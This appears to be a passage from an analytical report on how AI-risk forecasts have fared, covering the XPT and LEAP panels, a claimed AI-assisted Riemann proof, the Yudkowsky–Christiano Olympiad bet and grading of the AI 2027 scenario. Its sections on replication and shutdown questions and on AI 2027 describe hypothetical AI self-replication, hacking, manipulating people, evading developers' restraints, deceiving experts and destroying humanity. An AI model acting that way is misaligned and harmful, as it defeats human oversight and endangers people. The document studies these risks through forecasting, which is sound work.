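The second proof came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed is a Millennium problem and part of Hilbert's eighth problem. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

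A Lean check confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had done so. The joint certification covers the statement as well as the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the library's own version of the hypothesis.

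On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted another Navier–Stokes paper, about a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Nobody outside the team had checked the paper's claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, so it adds little evidence for now.

### Was AI responsible?

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and someone who cannot fully explain the decisive steps probably did not find them himself. The criteria don't require AI to work alone, although a strict judge could count the choice of approach as a key piece that a human supplied.

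People contributed less to OpenAI's proof, but the source of its ideas is disputed. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude, and that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. He said he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer, but stressed that he was not making an accusation. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

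If the model did absorb some of the pair's ideas, humans would deserve more of the credit. But the pair had also used AI tools to develop those ideas, so AI might still have found some of the key pieces.

The Clay Institute's own process for awarding its prize is slower. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that a solution must appear in a suitable journal and then survive at least two years of scrutiny. A proof published after 2027 could therefore miss the forecasting deadline if the Open Philanthropy panel decided to wait for the prize. The 2023 criteria don't require the panel to wait. Its members have to decide whether there is a solution and where the key pieces came from. On an ordinary reading, the criteria are met, most clearly by the Riemann proof.

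### A result that favors the skeptics

If the panel agrees that the answer is yes, the skeptics' 20% beats the concerned camp's 10% by 2 to 1.

An onlooker who relied only on scores would, oddly, become less worried about catastrophe despite AI turning out to be more capable than either camp thought likely. If the onlooker had trusted the two medians equally, they would have put the risk at about 10%, halfway between the camps' final forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. After the proofs, the onlooker would give the skeptics two thirds of the weight and lower the estimate to just under 7%.

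The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence is weak. Both medians came from forecasts that took at most ten minutes, and both camps thought the event would probably not happen. The two proofs also count as one result because there was only one question.

The proofs are no better as evidence about the risk itself. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% if AI produced a proof and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned camp's medians would be 20% and 23.75%, but the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a proof would reassure them. The camps' medians at the end of the study were also 0.12% and 20%, so many participants probably repeated their existing forecast. In addition, each camp's two medians can come from different people.

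Some skeptics doubt that an advanced AI would want to harm people, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives them no reason to change their minds. It should change the minds of people who were unworried because they thought AI would never do original research, but few skeptics in this study held that view, since most expected powerful AI by 2100.

### Seventeen million lines of code

The coding question, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, was whether an AI could "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. Alpöge's library is 1,700 times that length, and independent programs have checked its logic.

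It is debatable whether the library counts. A proof in Lean is an unusual kind of program because the computer rejects any step that does not follow, so an AI can make thousands of mistakes and keep only what passes. Someone who asks for a payroll system or a hospital database has no such checker, and can get a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. One success also doesn't show that an AI can do this reliably. We would need to know how often similar projects fail, and people rarely announce failed proofs. Alpöge's part in the work complicates the matter further, since the question is about what an AI can construct.

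### Replication and shutdown

The replication question requires METR or a similar evaluator to find all three abilities. The evaluator can set its own standard for each and rely on tests that closely simulate real conditions. If evaluators disagree, a panel will try to work out what most of them believe.

Under these rules, the answer depends on an evaluator's conclusion rather than on events in the news. If an AI copied itself onto a stranger's server tomorrow, the answer would not be yes until an evaluator had concluded that leading models had all three abilities. An evaluator could reach that conclusion from a realistic simulation even if no AI had ever escaped. High scores on separate parts of the task, such as renting a server or copying files, would not be enough unless the evaluator judged that a model could combine those parts.

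The shutdown question resolves yes only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $10 million, after it has shown at least one of seven kinds of behavior without being directed to. These behaviors include hacking, opening a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, taking a large amount of computing power, and getting around its developers' attempts to restrain it.

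The criteria are loose in two ways. The shutdown must come after the behavior but need not be a response to it, so the question could technically resolve yes if a company retired an old model to save money and that model had once hacked something during a test. It is also unclear whether a temporary stop counts as disabling a system. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, and its developer halted it, added safeguards and restarted it a month later, the hacking would fit the list of behaviors, but the halt might not be enough, and the question has no named judge to decide.

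### One event, two readings

The two camps could also disagree about what such an incident means. Judging by several of their arguments from 2023, the skeptics would see it as a failure that people contained and corrected. James thought that AI experts underrated "very good but not perfect guardrails". Gus said that demonstrations of AI pursuing goals such as acquiring resources would just mean that people would not trust AI to act on its own.

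A concerned participant could see the same incident as the behavior they had warned about. Teshi had argued that the leading labs were reckless and neglected straightforward safety measures. On that view, a break-in shows that the developer was not careful enough, and the next system will be harder to stop.

Both readings can be partly right, because one is about whether AI behaves dangerously and the other is about whether people can control it when it does. The details of an incident can help us judge how much control people had. The skeptics have a good case if the developer noticed within minutes and the fix worked, but the incident is hard to call contained if the victim noticed first or the same thing happened again after the fix.

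The forecasts from 2023 also limit how far either camp can reinterpret an event afterward. The median skeptic's risk estimate would be 0.20% after a power-seeking shutdown and 0.12% without one. The difference is small, but a skeptic with those numbers should not treat a shutdown as good news. The concerned camp's median would be 30% after a shutdown and about 18% without one.

The camps' medians would move in opposite directions on a similar question about whether a leading model would be shown to be capable of deceiving human experts over a sustained period. The skeptics' median would be 0.22% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, while the concerned camp's would be 18% after a yes and 21.33% after a no. These were quick forecasts from a few people, so the concerned camp's difference may be noise. But Wesley and Zoe both expected a yes on the replication question to reassure them.

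Asking both camps for new forecasts soon after an incident is a practical way to test the two readings. Someone who believes the developer has fixed the problem should give a low probability to a similar incident within a year, and someone who believes the problem is getting worse should give a high one.

### Government action and company action

The question on testing was whether the US government would implement "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Voluntary testing would not count, even under an agreement between the government and AI companies. But the wording doesn't specify which systems the rule must cover or who must test them. A rule that applied only to medical software might count, so part of the gap between the camps' forecasts could come from reading the question differently.

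The gap on the testing question may also reflect first impressions more than either camp's considered view of American politics, because the camps forecast that question only in a ten-minute version. The organizers asked twice about a list of 12 policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the ten-minute version, the concerned camp gave a 65% chance that the US would adopt at least four of them, and the skeptics gave 15%. In the one-hour version, which required at least five, the order reversed, with the concerned camp at 36% and the skeptics at 50%.

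A pause counts only if it is international, enforced and at least six months long, and if it covers research and development on AI capabilities. A lab that stops training its own models for a few weeks or cancels a release does not qualify. Such decisions could still matter to a forecaster because they show how companies respond to danger, but they are weak evidence about whether an enforced pause will happen, since a company can reverse its own decision at any time. An enforced pause would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 9% and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.09%.

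### Cyberattacks and sudden efficiency gains

The cyberattack question requires that at least half of the ten most expensive attacks before 2030 rely on AI and that a breach has killed or injured at least 100 people. The first condition cannot be settled early, because a more expensive attack could change the list. The criteria also give no starting date, so attacks from before modern AI might take up some of the ten places.

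The question could resolve yes without AI having acted on its own. Criminals could use AI to write convincing emails, and the breach that hurt people need not involve AI at all. This may be why the concerned group's median forecast would be 21% whether the answer is yes or no.

The efficiency question is closer to what worries the concerned camp. It resolves yes if the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark falls to one hundredth of its previous level within a month. Xander, one of the concerned participants, estimated in 2023 that efficiency was improving tenfold every two years. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take four years, 48 times as long as the question allows. Both camps tended to think that only an AI improving itself could make such a gain within a month.

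However, the public record could show a sudden drop if a lab kept several years of improvements secret and then published them together, even though no such drop had happened inside the lab. The criteria also don't specify whether the computing power is for training a model or for running it, so whoever resolves the question will have to decide what to compare before measuring the gain.

### Have people changed their minds as they said they would?

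The mathematics result is a poor test of this because hardly anyone had said it would change their mind. If a skeptic's forecast rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, we can't tell whether the proofs were the reason, because the skeptics' median rose by the same amount during the two months of the study.

The replication question would be a much better test, since in the one-hour version the skeptics' median would rise tenfold after a yes. In the ten-minute version, however, their median after a yes was only 0.25%, so it is unclear how large a change they predicted. A skeptic who moved to 0.25% after the event would match the ten-minute forecast but fall well short of the one-hour forecast.

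People should also update before a deadline arrives. Riley, a concerned participant, put catastrophe at 30% and gave the replication question a 55% chance of a yes. If three and a half years pass without a yes, and Riley thinks a yes is equally likely at any time, the chance of a yes before the deadline should fall to about 35%, and Riley's forecast of catastrophe to about 28%. A change this small would be easy to miss, and someone who expected the dangerous abilities to arrive late would update even less.

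Some participants had also updated their forecasts in anticipation of later events. One concerned participant went from 21% to 18% during the study because it now seemed somewhat likely that the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. Because the forecast already reflects the chance of such rules, it should fall only a little further if they are adopted and go back up if they are not.

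Outsiders cannot check most of this from public statements, because the participants used aliases. The institute would have to ask the same 22 people again, ideally soon after a question resolves and before other news arrives. McCaslin and colleagues collected new forecasts from seven of the skeptics in early 2024, but that was too early to reflect either proof.

The two questions about peers changing their minds are easier to follow, but the one about superforecasters depends on a new survey in 2030, so nothing they say before then can settle it. The one about five named alignment researchers can resolve as soon as three of them say they have halved their estimates. But the organizers did not include the researchers' starting estimates in the question, so a judge would have to take their word for what they used to believe.

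## How the near-term forecasts of experts and superforecasters scored

Most of the 2023 questions cannot be scored until about 2030, but 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved by the middle of 2025. The 172 presumably counts each deadline separately, since participants worked on 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. It also found that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others.

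### An overall tie

The resolved questions were about biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They gave probabilities for events, and a median and four other percentiles for quantities such as prices. The percentiles show how surprised each person would be by a given result.

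The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores were spread. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The experts in this comparison were forecasting in their own fields, so the superforecasters matched them on their own subjects. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

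However, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules: predicting that nothing will change, and extending the current trend. According to the institute, this is because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such questions also make a tie likely. If one person gives an event 1%, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen, the odds shift toward the first person by only 2%. It would take about 150 independent results like that to reach odds of 20 to 1.

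Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat extrapolating the trend. A median helps by offsetting high guesses with low ones, but it couldn't correct the forecasts on AI, because nearly everyone guessed too low.

### Too low on AI, too high on green technology

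The table shows the four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute singles out. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The first two columns of figures give the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

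| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Odds in the experts' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better on all four, although they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. The two groups had nearly agreed about benchmark scores in 2030, but for these earlier dates the experts thought a large jump was more likely than the superforecasters did.

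If the four results are independent, their odds multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single result, the typical odds are only 2.8 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Even that may overstate the experts' advantage, because the institute was highlighting surprises, and a list of surprisingly fast advances favors whoever expected the most progress.

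According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, a separate experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found a similar pattern. He tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still forecasting too low. The experiment is not fully independent confirmation, because it overlapped with the XPT in time and also included MATH, but it suggests that people who work on these systems corrected their mistake sooner.

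The XPT's debates did not always help. The experts' initial forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run were much higher than the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. People who argued for low figures said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back. If the leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4 is right, the discussion moved the experts' forecasts in the wrong direction.

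Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

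The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which helped their scores on AI but hurt them on climate technology. These were mostly different experts, so we can't conclude that the AI specialists expected fast change in everything. But part of their advantage may have come from enthusiasm for their own field, since a forecaster who always expects rapid progress would have looked perceptive about AI between 2022 and 2025 whether or not they understood it.

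### Were the better forecasters more worried?

The proposal to judge the camps by their near-term forecasts depends on whether people's accuracy is related to their estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of various risks by 2100. A correlation of 1 would mean that risk estimates rose in exact proportion to accuracy, and −1 that they fell. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

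The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates. To estimate the uncertainty of each median, it used bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the same people, with repeats, and measuring how much the median varied. Accuracy was not consistently associated with any particular view of the risk. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

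With all 169 tournament participants, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 between worry about AI and forecasting accuracy. With only the 110 or so people who stayed to the end, the correlation would have to be 0.26 to have the same chance of being detected. For the roughly 30 AI experts alone, it would have to be 0.49, so the tournament provides very little evidence about whether the more worried AI experts were better or worse forecasters than their colleagues.

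Thirty-eight questions, many about events that almost nobody expected, give only a rough measure of someone's forecasting skill, and luck in the scores makes a real link between skill and worry harder to see. If half the variation in people's accuracy was luck, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.21. The tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship, though it would probably have detected a strong one.

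The overall accuracy score also combines subjects that may have little to do with each other. Someone who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen would get a middling score, though only the language model forecast seems relevant to AI risk. Correlating estimates of AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a more direct test, but luck would affect the result even more, because there were only a handful of AI questions and most depended on the same trend.

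The result weakens one argument for the low estimates, which is that better forecasters worry less about AI risk. XPT participants who were better at predicting events did not tend to give lower estimates of AI risk, although those who were better at predicting other people's forecasts did.

### Experts and superforecasters are not the two camps

In the 2023 collaboration, the split between concerned and skeptical participants nearly matched the split between experts and superforecasters. Hadshar notes that all the concerned participants were domain experts. But the organizers had picked these people because they disagreed, so the match doesn't show that experts in general are concerned or that superforecasters in general are skeptical.

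The XPT's groups were much more mixed. Its AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, so at least half of them were well below the 10% or so that marks the concerned camp. Some superforecasters were extremely worried. In the tournament's first stage, one put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's median was one in a million. Outside the tournament, 13 members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters known for their accuracy, gave a 25% probability that AI would take over against human wishes by 2100, assuming no catastrophe happens before people develop advanced AI that can plan and understand its strategic situation. Their forecast was about takeover rather than extinction, but it still suggests substantial concern about AI.

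Comparing professions can therefore give the wrong answer about which camp forecast better. The table uses invented numbers for 100 experts and 100 superforecasters. It shows the average probability each subgroup gave to an AI result that then happened.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Both professions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% (40 people) | 8% (5 people) | 18.7% |
| Not concerned | 28% (60 people) | 10% (95 people) | 17.0% |

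The experts did much better than the superforecasters. Across both groups combined, people concerned about AI risk also did better than the unconcerned, but within each profession they did worse. They come out ahead overall only because most of them are experts, who know the field. Someone who saw only the averages for the two professions might wrongly credit the advantage to the concerned camp's views.

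To compare the camps, researchers need to sort people by how likely they think a catastrophe is, and then compare people with similar expertise. In the XPT, some of these groups would be very small.

### A panel with newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The surveys began in June 2025 and run roughly monthly. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years toward the expert panel.

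According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's design and early results, says that most of the superforecasters earned their title in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies, and the rest on the public website Good Judgment Open. Their records are therefore mainly in geopolitics. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total.

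LEAP has two advantages over the XPT for this purpose. Its members made their forecasts after ChatGPT had become familiar, so a single product release is less likely to have surprised them all. They can also update their views in each survey, which lets the institute see who corrects mistakes fastest.

Most of the panel's questions have not resolved, but AI systems have already matched or exceeded some of its forecasts. For example, they have surpassed the forecast in the fourth survey, on AI research and development, for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute comments in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So experts may still be making the same mistake they made in 2022.

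The panel also forecast when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The 2023 version of the question was stricter, requiring AI to be responsible for the key pieces of a solution. The dispute over how much Alpöge and Buckmaster contributed therefore matters much less for the newer question.

Another LEAP survey covered when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. This means that no difference was detected, which is weaker than showing that none exists. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* counters that superforecasters still lead overall. On questions taken from prediction markets,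 it gives them a score of 0.40, compared with 0.59 for the nearest AI system, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reasonably points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range ones with plenty of data.

### Two forecasts that are almost the same

A forecast can be informative about AI but useless for comparing groups, as one question in a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 shows. Panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

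On May 8, METR's measurements showed a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and completed more than four fifths of the rise the experts had expected by the end of the year. With almost eight months left, a further improvement of only 13% would reach the superforecasters' median.

If the final figure is much higher, both groups will have been too low, but the result will be only weak evidence about which group forecasts better. Suppose each group thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the result will be between 60% and 165% of its median, a range of roughly 2.1 to 5.6 hours for the experts. Even a result of 12 hours would then favor the superforecasters by only about 1.2 to 1. If the superforecasters' forecast is exactly right, their expected lead on this question is 0.0017 nats, and it would take about 1,800 independent questions like this one to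 reach odds of 20 to 1 in their favor.

Experts, superforecasters and the public can each include people who expect catastrophe and people who dismiss it, so comparing these groups does not compare the two camps. Although the groups' medians are nearly equal, the concerned and skeptical members of the panel might differ greatly in their forecasts, or not at all. Sorting the same answers by each panelist's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would show which, and would take almost no work if the institute has collected those estimates.

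Superforecasters now sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the same survey, they gave AI an even chance of handling eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters had given even odds of "advanced AI" only by 2060, though the definitions and some of the people differ. Since superforecasters now expect AI to arrive slightly sooner than experts do, a belief in slower progress can't explain any remaining skepticism they have about catastrophe.

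LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress may be a poor test even after it resolves in 2030. The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misunderstood the question, because it was long and complicated and lacked a reminder that they were predicting how the panel would vote. Even a respondent who understood it could be right about AI and still lose points for misjudging the panel's vote. The LEAP team maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

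### What the errors mean for the risk estimates

One response to the XPT results is to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because the forecasters evidently misunderstood how fast the technology was improving. They gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%. On this view, superforecasters do well in geopolitics because they look to history and assume little will change. That habit fails when progress accelerates, and human extinction would be a bigger break with history than any other event.

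The scores support only part of this argument. Extending the current trend was one of the two simple rules that individual participants failed to beat over the whole set of questions, so paying attention to past trends was not the problem in general. Some participants misjudged the cost of training AI because they insisted that its rise could not last. They were wrong about when to trust a trend, but we can't infer from this how often people who rely on history will be wrong about extinction, for which there is no trend to extend.

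The other response is that the forecasters misjudged benchmarks, but the camps never disagreed about benchmarks. An AI that wins an Olympiad medal might have neither the goal of harming people nor the means to do it. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration can fairly make this defense because they took a position consistent with it beforehand. Most of them expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all mental work by 2100, and their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would not change if AI reached a high level of coding ability.

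The XPT superforecasters who answered the later survey gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, so for them the speed of progress was part of the disagreement. We can estimate how large a part from their answers. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, which implies about 0.11% if it did not. If a superforecaster with these views came to think AGI by 2070 was 50% likely, their estimate of extinction should rise to about 0.55%. If they became certain of it, the estimate would be 1%.

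The calculation is rough because it uses group medians, but it suggests that the benchmark results could justify a sizable increase without making the superforecasters concerned. The AI experts' median on the same assumption was 6%. That difference comes from beliefs about AGI's effects, which Olympiad results don't test.

For now, the superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are a good reason to distrust their 2022 dates for advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to reject their estimates of extinction. They may have been overconfident about harm too, but that inference assumes that accuracy on one subject carries over to the other. The XPT found no sign of a link between near-term accuracy and views on risk, though the evidence is too weak to rule one out.

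On this evidence alone, even a reader who accepts the whole case against the superforecasters should not be very worried. Someone who had trusted the XPT's two groups equally would have put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 1.7%, halfway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. That estimate rises to 2.3% if the four AI results favor the experts by 2.8 to 1, and to almost 3% if they favor them by 65 to 1. Ignoring the superforecasters completely gives 3%, still far below the 20% that the concerned camp gave in 2023 for a somewhat wider definition of catastrophe.

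More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights the question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. On another question, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, so the answer can do little to show which group is more accurate. The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 are the most relevant to the dispute, but the median was only 0.35% among experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. If no catastrophe happens, the odds will therefore shift toward the superforecasters by only about a third of 1%.

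## Public bets, debates and graded scenarios

The XPT's organizers scored groups of forecasters. A few people who write about AI have instead made public predictions under their own names. The best-known case began in November 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both work on AI alignment and feared that AI could destroy humanity.

### The search for a question

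Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI revolution would be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Christiano also expects a fairly gradual "takeoff", meaning AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thinks AI will probably bring very fast economic growth before it can overpower us. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive jump may come before AI has changed the economy much.

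Despite their large disagreement, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a suitable bet. Yudkowsky named three events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers of average skill earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first, and he expected the second only after people had faced the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on the doubling, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once it was clear that no time remained for it to happen.

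They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make some surprising predictions, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. A remark by Rob Bensinger in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky suggests why. He imagined an undiscovered algorithm that could do scientific reasoning as well as a person without much computing power. If such an algorithm exists, the years before anyone finds it could still look much as Christiano expects.

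Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky said he would give at least 16%. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave 8% for a gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 and 4% for solving the hardest problem. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the forecasts and explains how he would update his views.

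### What the Olympiad result showed

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A prediction market on the bet resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. This outcome favors Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, whereas no AI winning gold would have favored Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, his expected lead from the question was 0.035 nats, so he would have needed about 87 independent questions like it to reach odds of 20 to 1.

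Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader thought this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his figure to a footnote.

Neither man had thought a gold medal likely. Early in the prediction market, one trader's betting lowered the estimate from 58% to 40%. Anyone who had forecast 58% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 3.6 to 1, whatever they thought about the danger. The bet therefore couldn't provide evidence for the concerned camp over the skeptical one, since both men were concerned and both underestimated the technology.

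The result mattered more to Christiano as evidence about AI itself. He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt ("hard") takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had therefore agreed in advance to move toward Yudkowsky's view in their original argument. He would move less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem, and the 2025 systems solved five of the six problems but not the last. He gave no figure for how his estimate of catastrophe would change.

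Christiano also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether trends continue or whether progress is smooth in areas that attract heavy investment. Yudkowsky had also made only modest claims for the bet, describing his doubling of the Metaculus figure as a small step. One reader complained of losing track of which beliefs about the world had caused the disagreement.

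### How the authors of a scenario graded it

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many more predictions at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which automates programming and then AI research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, people slow AI development and things turn out better. In the other, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers (tportal, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*).

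The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only the year its authors considered most likely, and their median dates were later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though any particular detail might be unlikely.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) grades the scenario's first year. Each numerical prediction gets a multiplier, which is 1 if progress kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value by October, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario,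 at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

The reported figure of roughly 65% of the scenario's pace comes from averaging the multipliers within each category and then combining the categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven are counted as exactly on schedule, the 75% average implies that the other eight averaged 53%.

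In the scenario, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved these dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grades depend on some debatable choices. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, grew 1.04 times as fast as one version of the forecast predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the originally published version, which contained an error. The forecasters also gave a grade of only 17% to their prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, Lifland explained that this was mostly because they now think AI was helping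 less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so progress had a lower starting point.

Outsiders can grade a prediction differently from the people who made it. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 72%. Its authors later reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had scored 74.5%, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported 80% for the same model, noted that another reached 82% in September, and called the forecast remarkably close. By August, AI had made 19% of the predicted gain if the 74.5% score is used, and 62% if the 80% score is used.

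In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the scenario's team graded it again and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used about 75% when he revised his own dates. The update dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. This removed one of the worst misses, so part of the improvement may come from the change in which predictions were counted.

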